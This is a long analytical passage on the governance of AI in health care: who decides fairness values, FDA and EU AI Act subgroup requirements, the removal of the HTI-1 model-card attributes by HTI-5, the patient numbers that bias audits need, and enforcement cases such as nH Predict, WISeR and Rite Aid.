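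Patients have very little control over which values are enforced. They can refuse a treatment, complain, sue or sometimes change hospitals, but they often do not know that a model was involved. They have the strongest claim to a say because they bear the consequences. But they disagree with one another, and one patient's choice about a scarce resource affects everyone else who needs it.

Organisations can represent patients collectively. *Building a Healthier Future*, by the NAACP, the largest civil rights organisation for Black Americans, argues that patients should have a right to know whether and how AI is used in their care, how well it was validated on representative data, and what risks it poses. It also calls for documented results for each subgroup and for data-sharing agreements that give patients more power over their data. The NAACP has an unusually good claim to speak for its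 members because they propose and vote on its resolutions, including a growing number on AI. However, it wrote the document with Sanofi, a drug company that has its own interest in health data. Patients need to know about a decision before they can challenge it, but a right to know would still leave the decisions to others.

### Daniels and Sabin's conditions

Since each of these claims is incomplete, it may be more useful to ask how a decision was made. In 1997 the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin argued that reasonable people will continue to disagree about how to ration health care, so its legitimacy has to come from a fair process. They called their standard "accountability for reasonableness". It has four conditions:

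1. Publicity: the decision and the reasons for it are public.
2. Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources.
3. Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the organisation changes it in response to good arguments or new evidence.
4. Enforcement: a regulator or the organisation itself makes sure that the first three conditions hold.

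Daniels and Sabin developed these conditions while studying US health insurers, so a dispute over an insurer's software is a good test of them. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care after leaving hospital, based on the records of about six million earlier patients. In 2023 the news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the predicted length. Families sued that November, alleging that the company had stopped paying for care because of the predictions. UnitedHealth replied that the program only helps to plan care and that the company follows Medicare's criteria when deciding coverage.

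The process does badly on publicity, because patients could not examine how the program calculated the number of days. Relevance depends on how staff used the estimate. Outcomes for similar patients are a good reason to start planning a discharge on day 14, but not to stop paying that day for someone who still cannot stand up. A target of 1% would leave staff little room to make that distinction.

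Patients had a right to appeal. The lawsuit alleges that only about 0.2% of them did, and that more than 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. AMIA gives a similar reversal rate, about 80%, for Medicare Advantage as a whole. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the rate would be lower if every denial were appealed. Still, an appeal gives little protection to a frail patient who has to pay for a nursing home while waiting for the result.

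Enforcement existed but was weak. FAH notes that the agency that runs Medicare had already said that insurers remain responsible when they use automated systems. The agency could audit insurers, but journalists and families brought this dispute to public attention. If the allegations are true, the process fails the first condition, probably fails the second and meets the third only formally.

The US lung score would do much better on this test, since its weights, simulations and committee discussions are public, and its latest weights expire unless the board renews them. Many patients and doctors still think those weights are wrong. Critics of Daniels and Sabin argue that a process can meet all four conditions and still reach an unjust result, and that someone has to decide who counts as "fair-minded". The conditions are most useful for identifying decisions that nobody should be expected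 to accept.

### Citizens' juries on health AI

A citizens' jury is one way to decide what fair-minded people would accept. A small group chosen to resemble the population hears from experts, deliberates and makes recommendations.

Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021 on two English juries of 18 people, each of which met for five days. The jurors considered AI for diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys with recipients, selecting job candidates and choosing offenders for rehabilitation. In each case, more accurate systems gave less explanation of their decisions. For the two medical uses, jurors generally preferred accuracy, mainly because an error could be fatal. For jobs and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. These findings are a useful correction to the many policy texts that ask for explainable AI without distinguishing between uses.

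Stacy Carter and colleagues reported in 2024 on an Australian jury that considered when, if ever, health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The organisers sent random invitations and selected 30 adults to reflect the country's mix of age, gender, ancestry, education and place of residence. The jury lasted 18 days, 15 of them online and three in Sydney. Its main recommendation was an independently governed charter for AI in health care. The jury also made recommendations on fairness and bias, patients' choices, evaluation and training.

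Jurors have time to learn about the subject, unlike survey respondents. But the organisers choose the question and the experts, and a jury of 30 includes very few members of any small minority. Broader questions also produce answers that are less useful for specifying a system. The Australian jury could say that fairness matters and that someone independent should oversee it, but a developer would still need to know whether to equalise sensitivity or predictive value. The English juries were more informative on this kind of question because the organisers gave them a specific trade-off to consider.

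### Experiments on which fairness rule people prefer

Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause published an experiment in 2019 that tested which mathematical definition of fairness best matched people's judgments. Online workers in the US saw two models' predictions for the same ten people and chose the model they considered more discriminatory. Software selected each new pair to identify, in at most 20 questions, the definition that best matched that worker's choices. Demographic parity (flagging equal shares of each group) matched best for predictions of both reoffending and skin cancer, even when the researchers explained the alternatives.

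In other experiments, people preferred different rules. Galen Harrison and colleagues (2020) asked 502 people about models that help judges decide on bail, and found a slight preference for equalising false positive rates over equalising accuracy. In a 2019 study by Nripsuta Saxena and colleagues, participants dividing a loan between two applicants tended to favour shares in proportion to the applicants' likelihood of repaying, over equal shares or giving everything to the better applicant.

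Thomas Ploug and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 adults in Denmark to choose between hypothetical hospitals that used AI in different ways. A doctor's responsibility for the final decision accounted for 47% of the weight in their choices, an explanation of the decision for 27%, and discrimination testing for 15%. The respondents therefore cared about discrimination, but the result does not show which kind of test they wanted.

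The different findings are unsurprising because the studies asked about different decisions, offered different options and presented those options differently. Opinions about how to allocate care also depend on wording. Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk add that views of fairness vary with age, gender, education and knowledge of AI. A developer could probably find a study that supports the metric it already uses.

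Even if people's preferences were consistent, they would not always justify a rule. Skin cancer is far more common in White people than in Black people, so flagging equal shares of both groups makes as little sense as recalling equal shares of men and women for breast cancer. Participants who saw ten faces and a set of predictions may not have considered this difference in prevalence. A majority's preference also cannot settle what the majority owes to a minority, and a vote cannot make it possible to satisfy incompatible metrics at the same time.

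Preferences deserve more weight where several options are lawful and workable and the choice between them depends on what people value. For example, before choosing a threshold, a hospital could show patients how many needless biopsies each option would cause and how many cancers it would find early, and let them deliberate. The hospital could do the same for the five-point margin in the nursing programme, provided that it includes enough people from the groups most likely to be missed and publishes its reasons if it rejects the participants' advice.

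## How compliance is checked

Once the hospital has chosen a margin for its nursing programme, consulted patients and published its reasons, someone still has to check whether the model stays within the margin, and someone has to act if it does not. There are five kinds of check.

| Check | When it happens | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before sale | Poor results in the developer's own tests | Poor results in a particular hospital |
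| Disclosure | Before purchase and during use | Missing groups, untested uses, a doubtful target | False or incomplete statements |
| Audit | On a chosen date | Gaps between groups in the records | Gaps in small groups, errors in the records themselves |
| Monitoring | Throughout use | Changes after launch | Harm that nobody records |
| Sanction | After a failure | Facts that an investigator can demand | Failures that nobody reports |

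### What the FDA asks about subgroups

In the US, software meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is legally a medical device unless an exemption applies. By mid-2025 the FDA's public list of AI devices had more than 1,200 entries. Nearly all of them came through the 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Equivalence is a weak test of equity because, if nobody tested the older device on people over 80, a new one can match it without anyone learning how either performs in that age group.

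In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the FDA recommends that developers of AI devices describe how well their training and test data represent the intended patients, test the model on data it has not seen, and report its performance separately by characteristics such as age, sex, race and ethnicity, with a measure of uncertainty. The labelling should mention known biases and groups for which there was little data. The guidance is not binding, but a reviewer can request a missing analysis and delay the application, so most developers have reason to comply.

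The draft guidance sets no maximum gap in performance between groups, so a reviewer decides case by case whether a difference is acceptable, weighing it against the device's benefits. This is defensible, because a ten-point gap in sensitivity matters more for a stroke detector than for software that measures bone age. But an outsider cannot tell from the guidance what result would fail.

This format suits generative AI poorly because a model that writes free text has no single sensitivity to report for each group. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) describes an August 2026 discussion paper in which the FDA considers the technology's "unique risks", so the agency's approach is still at an early stage.

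### Software that escapes FDA review

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and does not give advice directly to patients.
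- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that reads mammograms fails the first condition of the exemption and needs review. One that reminds a doctor of the blood pressure guideline for a diabetic patient, and cites it, meets all four conditions. Risk scores are harder to classify. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly and treated many disease-specific scores as devices. It revised that guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation.

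Administrative software is also exempt, including much of the software used to decide who gets care. Examples are programs that predict missed appointments, insurers' estimates of how long a patient should stay in a nursing home, and the score that ranked patients by predicted cost. None of these makes a diagnosis. The FDA has also rarely reviewed models that hospitals build for their own use. A patient can therefore be refused a service because of a model that no regulator examined.

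### How often approved devices report demographic data

The FDA publishes a summary of each device it clears, and researchers have used these to see what developers tested. In 2021 Eric Wu and colleagues read the summaries for 130 AI devices and found that only 17 mentioned considering performance in demographic subgroups. In 2024 Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues examined the summaries for 692 devices approved between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, 18.4% reported their ages, and fewer than 1% gave any socioeconomic information.

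These figures cover only public information. The developer may have given the FDA a full subgroup analysis and left it out of the summary, so a missing result does not prove that the developer never ran the analysis. Many of the devices also predate the current advice. But a hospital choosing between two products has only the summary and whatever the seller will tell it, so an unpublished analysis does not help it choose.

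Even a complete subgroup analysis at approval would describe only the developer's test data. Models are usually approved before they are used at other hospitals, where the gaps between groups can change, as they did for the X-ray models trained in Boston and at Stanford.

### The EU AI Act's duties on risk and data

The EU's AI Act has more explicit requirements on bias, mainly for developers of "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must assess under existing device law. This includes most diagnostic software. Some uses are high-risk regardless of device law, including triaging emergency patients, pricing health insurance, and deciding for a public authority who is eligible for health services. The nursing score could be high-risk under the last of these if a public hospital in the EU used it to decide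 eligibility.

The developer of a high-risk system must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The developer must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, and test the system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. Defining them beforehand helps auditors because it prevents the developer from running ten fairness metrics and choosing one that the model passes, though the developer still picks the metric and the threshold.

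The Act's data duties are more specific. Developers must examine their data for biases that could harm health, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and must suit the place where people will use the system. A Swedish hospital's records might not be representative enough for a product sold in Sicily. The Act does not define "sufficiently", and European standards bodies have been slow to finish the technical standards meant to clarify such terms.

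### Using sensitive data to detect bias

European privacy law normally forbids the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. This creates a problem for anyone who wants to compare a model's results between ethnic groups. The AI Act adds an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on these conditions:

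- Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not do the job.
- The developer limits reuse, secures the data and applies privacy protections such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
- Nobody passes the data to other organisations.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.
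- Its records explain why using the data was necessary.

This exception is a sensible compromise between privacy and measurement, but it permits the use of data without requiring anyone to collect it. Where hospitals do not record ethnicity, a developer may be allowed to compare results across ethnic groups but lack the data to do so. The exception also covers only developers, so a hospital that wanted to audit a product it had bought would need another legal basis. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to deployers and to other kinds of AI.

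The deletion rule also has a drawback. A developer that deletes the data after fixing a gap has to assemble it again to find out whether the gap has reopened two years later.

### Overlap with device law and the delay to 2028

Medical device law in the EU already requires clinical evidence, risk management and surveillance after sale. The AI Act lets a developer combine its paperwork for the two laws, and the body that assesses the device checks both sets of requirements in one procedure. The AI Act mainly adds protection of rights. Device law requires a product's benefits to outweigh its risks to patients, and a product can meet this requirement overall while working less well for one group.

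The division between device law and the AI Act is clearest after launch. Developers of medical devices report injuries under device law, and the AI Act requires them to report only serious incidents that involve a breach of fundamental rights, so nobody reports the same injury twice. Discrimination is hard to notice from a single incident, though, because a missed tumour looks like an ordinary error until someone compares the rate of missed tumours between groups.

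In 2026 the EU postponed most of these requirements. AI in medical devices now has until 2 August 2028 to comply, a year later than planned, and the listed uses such as emergency triage have until 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards were not ready and that assessment bodies and small companies would have had to guess what compliance meant. This is a fair point, because the law leaves many terms undefined. But the delay means that another year's products will reach hospitals without the bias checks. Many may never undergo them, because a system already on sale when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly.

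Device makers had asked for more than a delay because they think the two laws duplicate each other. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where its high-risk duties would apply only through future device rules. That would be simpler for developers, but whether anyone checked for bias would then depend on how much of the Act those rules copied.

### The 31 source attributes

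The US chose disclosure for much of the software that the FDA does not review. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes, and 96% of them had it in 2021. ONC's January 2024 rule, HTI-1, required certified products that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, called "source attributes". People often call this list a model card or a nutrition label.

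| Subject | Number of attributes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Basic details | 4 | Who developed the tool, who paid for it, what it produces |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended patients and users |
| Cautions | 2 | Known risks and unsuitable uses |
| Development | 4 | Whether race, sex or age is an input, whom the training data represent |
| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to make results fair and reduce bias |
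| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool elsewhere, and on which patients |
| Performance figures | 5 | Validity and fairness in the developer's data and in outside data |
| Maintenance | 4 | How often anyone checks validity and fairness, results on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects faults |

HIMSS, an association for health information professionals, says in its *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) that the information had to be in plain language and available "via direct display, drill down, or link out". Developers had until the end of 2024 to supply it.

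In the nursing example, a complete card would have shown the hospital that the model predicted admissions, whether it used age or race, and whether anyone had compared its results between groups. A card for the cost score would have listed cost as the predicted outcome. This alone would not have revealed the bias, but it might have led someone to ask whether cost was a good proxy for illness in Black patients.

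The requirement had three weaknesses. ONC did not prescribe a fairness metric, so one developer could report the gap in sensitivity and another the gap in predictive value, and a buyer could not compare them. Developers could also mark some attributes as unavailable, including fairness results from outside data and from the hospital's own patients, which hospitals need most. Finally, the rule applied only to predictive tools that the certified developer itself supplied, so a hospital that connected another company's model to its records had no right to a card for that model. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, ONC had first proposed to cover every predictive tool that certified software enabled, but narrowed the rule after objections.

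### Why HTI-5 removed the attributes

On 26 October 2026 ONC finalised HTI-5, a rule that removes the attributes. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule also ends certified developers' duties to manage the risks of their predictive tools and to keep the information up to date. The changes take effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

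The agency had proposed this in December 2025. ASTP/ONC (2025), the proposal under the name the agency then used, starts from politics: President Trump had revoked the orders on racial equity and AI safety that HTI-1 cited, and had told agencies to reconsider actions based on the AI order. It then gives four practical reasons:

1. Software developers said that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. The agency had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute.
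2. The expected benefits had not appeared. In 2024 the agency had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone, and it now found no evidence that disclosure had improved how hospitals chose or used AI.
3. Certified developers had to disclose, while other companies selling similar AI did not.
4. The burden discouraged innovation.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the final rule, cites another reason given in the rule, that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health record software, said it was still studying the text but was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

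California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had answered the proposal point by point in a letter (California Department of Justice, 2026). In response to its first reason, he wrote that his office had been asking hospitals about algorithmic bias since August 2022. Many said they relied on the seller's word that a tool was unbiased and that the details were hidden behind "proprietary walls". Some had removed race from their data without checking whether this reduced bias. Providers also said they wanted clear information from developers. The letter cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI in which about 90% of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important, and reports that 36 health systems had begun using the coalition's model cards.

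Bonta replied to the concern about unequal treatment of companies that certification influences the whole market because nearly every hospital buys certified products, and that ONC should not lower its standard to a "lowest common denominator". He also argued that removing the cards shifts work to hospitals. Section 1557 requires hospitals to identify tools that use characteristics such as race or age, and the cards provided this information.

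The agency's evidence on use is weaker than it sounds. Hospitals had had the cards for less than a year when the agency proposed to abolish them, so the lack of published research is little evidence that nobody read them. The agency also looked mainly at use at the bedside. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public commenters opposed the removal, and that some pointed out that the cards' real readers are the teams that choose and oversee a hospital's software.

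California's evidence is also limited, because it shows that hospitals say they want information but not that the 31 attributes changed a purchase or helped a patient. The coalition's respondents had also joined an organisation that promotes such labels. The complaint about uneven coverage was justified, but it could have been a reason to extend the rule if ONC had had the legal power. On balance, the case for redesigning the cards for purchasing committees was stronger than the case for abolishing them, but neither side had measured the cards' effect.

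The argument that other regulators already deal with the matter is the least convincing part of the decision. Many of these tools escape FDA review, and a hospital can hardly comply with the non-discrimination rule if it does not know what is in the software. HHS's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the entire rule, which removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The proposal would have removed 34, so ONC conceded many points during the consultation, but not this one. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC predicts that developers will have more time for "providers' specific technological needs", and hospitals could now test that by asking developers to provide the same information voluntarily.

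### How many patients an audit needs

An audit does not depend on the developer's account, because the auditor runs the model on patient records and compares its output with what happened. The main obstacle is the number of patients. To estimate a sensitivity *s* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) / *m*²

people who have the condition. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of five percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 true cases. If 10% of patients have the condition, the auditor needs 2,460 members of the group to find that many. If the group makes up 5% of the hospital's patients, the hospital must have treated about 49,200 people.

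| Margin | True cases needed | Patients needed, group is 20% of the total | Patients needed, group is 5% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 3,100 | 12,400 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 12,300 | 49,200 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 34,150 | 136,600 |
| ±2 points | 1,537 | 76,850 | 307,400 |

A hospital with 10,000 suitable patients a year would need almost five years to see enough patients for the five-point margin, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. If a condition affects 1% of patients instead of 10%, all the required patient numbers are ten times as large.

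Showing that a gap is small takes even more data than estimating one group's sensitivity. Suppose the model finds 80% of cases both in the minority and in everyone else, and the hospital has promised that the minority's figure is no more than five points lower. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating this by the usual standard of proof, the auditor needs about 530 minority cases, which means auditing about 106,000 patients. A smaller audit will often show neither compliance nor a breach, so a hospital that reports "no significant difference" after a small audit may have been unable to detect one.

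Auditors can work with less data in several ways. To measure sensitivity, an auditor can search several years of records for confirmed cases in the minority group and run the model on those alone. This saves work but is only possible if such cases exist. Several hospitals can pool their records, though this may hide a problem that occurs in only one of them. An auditor can also test calibration across the whole range of scores, which uses information from every patient rather than only those on one side of a threshold.

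More records do not help if they leave out the people the model missed. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a disease. The model flags 80 in the first group and 60 in the second, and the hospital confirms the diagnosis in all of them. Of those it missed, five in each group later get a diagnosis elsewhere in the hospital. The records then show a sensitivity of 94% (80/85) in the first group and 92% (60/65) in the second, although the true figures are 80% and 60%. To measure the true gap, the hospital would have to examine a random sample of people the model did not flag, which costs money and subjects some healthy people to tests.

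Independent audits can still reveal a lot about overall accuracy. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis model from Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital records, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, while the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model, and Epic later overhauled it. Few hospitals had the staff to run such a study, and this one examined accuracy across all patients rather than equity.

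### The HEAAL framework

An audit of predictions cannot show whether the hospital chose a good problem or whether flagged patients received help. Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL), which Jee Young Kim and colleagues published in 2024, is a procedure for checking the whole process. Clinicians, managers, engineers and regulatory experts from US health organisations designed it. It has 37 steps for a tool already in use and 34 for a new one, and lists the people to involve and the data to use for each step.

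The steps cover five subjects: accountability, fairness, fitness for purpose, reliability and validity, and transparency. They follow eight decisions a hospital makes when it adopts AI. In the nursing programme, those decisions might raise the following questions.

| Decision | A question for the nursing programme |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Which patients already have the most avoidable admissions? |
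| Choosing the tool | Does predicting admissions overlook people who rarely reach a hospital? |
| Defining success | Which gap between groups would count as failure? |
| Designing the work around it | How will nurses reach deaf patients or people without a phone? |
| Testing before launch | Does the model work in each group on the hospital's own records? |
| Launching | Do staff know which patients the model tends to miss? |
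| Monitoring | Do flagged patients in every group accept a place and benefit? |
| Updating or retiring | Who can switch the model off, and on what evidence? |

Unlike a fairness metric, HEAAL would direct attention to the phone calls in English during working hours. But it prescribes procedures without setting limits, so a hospital could complete all 34 steps carefully and still conclude that a large gap was acceptable. An inspector can check that the steps took place, which is useful, but cannot infer from this that the programme is equitable.

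The published testing of HEAAL was preliminary, and nobody has yet shown that hospitals using it end up with smaller disparities than others. HEAAL requires more than 30 steps for each tool, which is a heavy load for a hospital with a hundred tools and one part-time statistician. Kim and colleagues present the list partly to show how much support such work requires. A small hospital would do better to complete every step for the few tools that decide who gets care than to rush through the steps for all its tools.

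### How many hospitals test for bias

In a 2025 paper, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, mostly from the supplier of their health records system. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals that had more money or built their own models were more likely to run such tests, so patients at poorer hospitals are less likely to benefit from local checks.

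ONC's analysis of the 2024 survey is more encouraging. It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% evaluated it after putting it into use. The two analyses may have counted partial testing differently, so the difference between their results does not reliably measure progress over one year.

Both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports, and neither shows how good the tests were. A hospital that once compared men with women on 300 records could truthfully say it had tested for bias. Given the arithmetic above, many hospitals that test for bias probably cannot detect a moderate gap in any group smaller than a fifth of their patients. California's inquiry also suggests that testing is weak, since hospitals there often passed on the seller's assurance without running their own test.

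Hospitals seem aware of the problem. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the health sector asked HHS for help with governance and evaluating AI tools. Four months later, HHS removed the requirement that would have given hospitals the developers' own test results.

### Monitoring after launch

Monitoring is supposed to catch problems that approval and a single audit cannot, such as a model getting worse when the mix of patients changes. Device makers and hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA. Boris Babic and colleagues found in 2025 that the agency had received only 943 reports linked to 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, nearly all of them about a handful of products. Most AI errors probably go unreported, because a doctor who misses a disease that the software also missed has no reason to blame the software.

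Reports of individual harm are also a poor way to find unequal treatment. Nobody knows how many patients from each group a device assessed, so nobody can calculate each group's rate of harm. Detecting a disparity requires regular figures by group, which HTI-1 encouraged through a question about how often developers checked fairness. After 28 December, the federal certification programme will no longer require certified developers to monitor their predictive tools' performance, which leaves that work to hospitals.

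### What records revealed about Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare now uses AI itself through WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a pilot that began in six states in January 2026. Companies use AI to help decide whether traditional Medicare will pay for certain treatments that officials consider prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. A clinician must review a request before the company can refuse it. The companies receive part of the money Medicare saves, which gives them a reason to refuse requests.

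The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records and published a second set on 27 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of these records, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six companies in the first three months over late decisions, apparently inaccurate refusals and an online portal that was not ready at launch. Medicare did not announce the demands publicly.

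In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and after clinicians reviewed the rest, the share rose to 84%. Of every 100 requests, the AI left 38 unapproved and clinicians approved 22 of those, or 58%. That 58% is not quite an error rate, because a cautious system might send every doubtful request to a person, in which case a high approval rate at the second stage would show that the arrangement worked. But the patients whose requests went to a clinician waited longer, and software deciding alone would probably have refused many people whom a clinician thought should be treated.

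Medicare officials monitoring compliance noticed problems within months and demanded corrections, but the public learned of this only through a lawsuit. The reported problems were delay, accuracy and readiness, not differences between groups of patients. Overall totals would be unlikely to reveal such differences. If 5% of requests came from patients with limited English and clinicians approved 60% of theirs and 84% of everyone else's, the overall approval rate would be 82.8%, only 1.2 percentage points lower than if they had approved 84% for both groups. Medicare would have to publish approvals, refusals and waiting times by group for anyone to see the gap.

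### Which cases have led to sanctions

Regulators can fine a company, restrict its marketing or order it to stop using a system. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, breaching them can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. US authorities have mostly used older laws. The table lists some of the best-known cases involving medical software, and one involving a pharmacy chain.

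| Case | Main concern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission and two apps that claimed to detect melanoma, 2015 | Accuracy | Orders against unsupported claims |
| New York regulators and the cost score, 2019 | Equity | Letter telling UnitedHealth to stop using it unless it could show that it did not discriminate |
| US Justice Department and Practice Fusion, 2020 | Kickbacks | $145 million settlement |
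| California and hospital algorithms, 2022 | Equity | Inquiry |
| Federal Trade Commission and Rite Aid, 2023 | Accuracy and equity | Five-year ban on facial recognition for security |
| Texas and Pieces Technologies, 2024 | Accuracy | Settlement without a fine |
| Medicare and four WISeR companies, 2026 | Accuracy and delay | Compliance demands |

Pieces Technologies advertised an extremely low rate of serious errors for the software it sold to summarise patients' records. Texas said the figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculates any such figure it advertises. In its letter, California uses the case to argue that hospitals cannot simply trust what developers tell them. The case could equally support the view that a model card's reliability depends on the developer's honesty.

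Practice Fusion, a supplier of health records software, took money from an opioid manufacturer to design alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe the kind of opioid the manufacturer sold. The alerts were simple rules, not AI, and the case was about corruption, but it explains why "who paid for it" was among the 31 attributes.

Rite Aid's case has the clearest finding about unequal effects. The company's camera system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and the Federal Trade Commission found that false matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. However, the pharmacy used the system for security rather than patient care. In the two cases in the table purely about equity in care, the authorities asked questions and issued a warning, and neither case led to a public penalty comparable to Practice Fusion's.

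One explanation is that accuracy is easier to prove than equity. When a company publishes an accuracy figure, an investigator can check it against the evidence under ordinary laws against deceptive advertising. Companies often publish no figure for equity, and the law often sets no limit. In the US, equity cases are even harder to prove because most disparate-impact enforcement for race has ended.

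States have begun to impose more specific duties. A California law in force since January 2025 requires health insurers that use AI to review treatment to apply it fairly and equitably and to open it to inspection by regulators. Bonta's office also issued advice that year on how existing state law applies to AI. One of its examples of a possible violation is double-booking patients whom software expects to miss an appointment. The University of California, San Francisco, reported that a model for predicting missed appointments led to more double-booking of marginalised patients. Another example, which closely matches the cost score, is using past insurance claims to allocate services in a way that disadvantages people who had little access to care.

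A developer's public or contractual statements about fairness can also become enforceable. If an audit shows a much larger gap between groups than the developer promised, the hospital may be able to withhold payment, and an attorney general might treat the promise as deceptive. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group can insist on these terms, but a rural hospital with only one available supplier may have to accept the standard contract unless its state or a group of hospitals negotiates for it.
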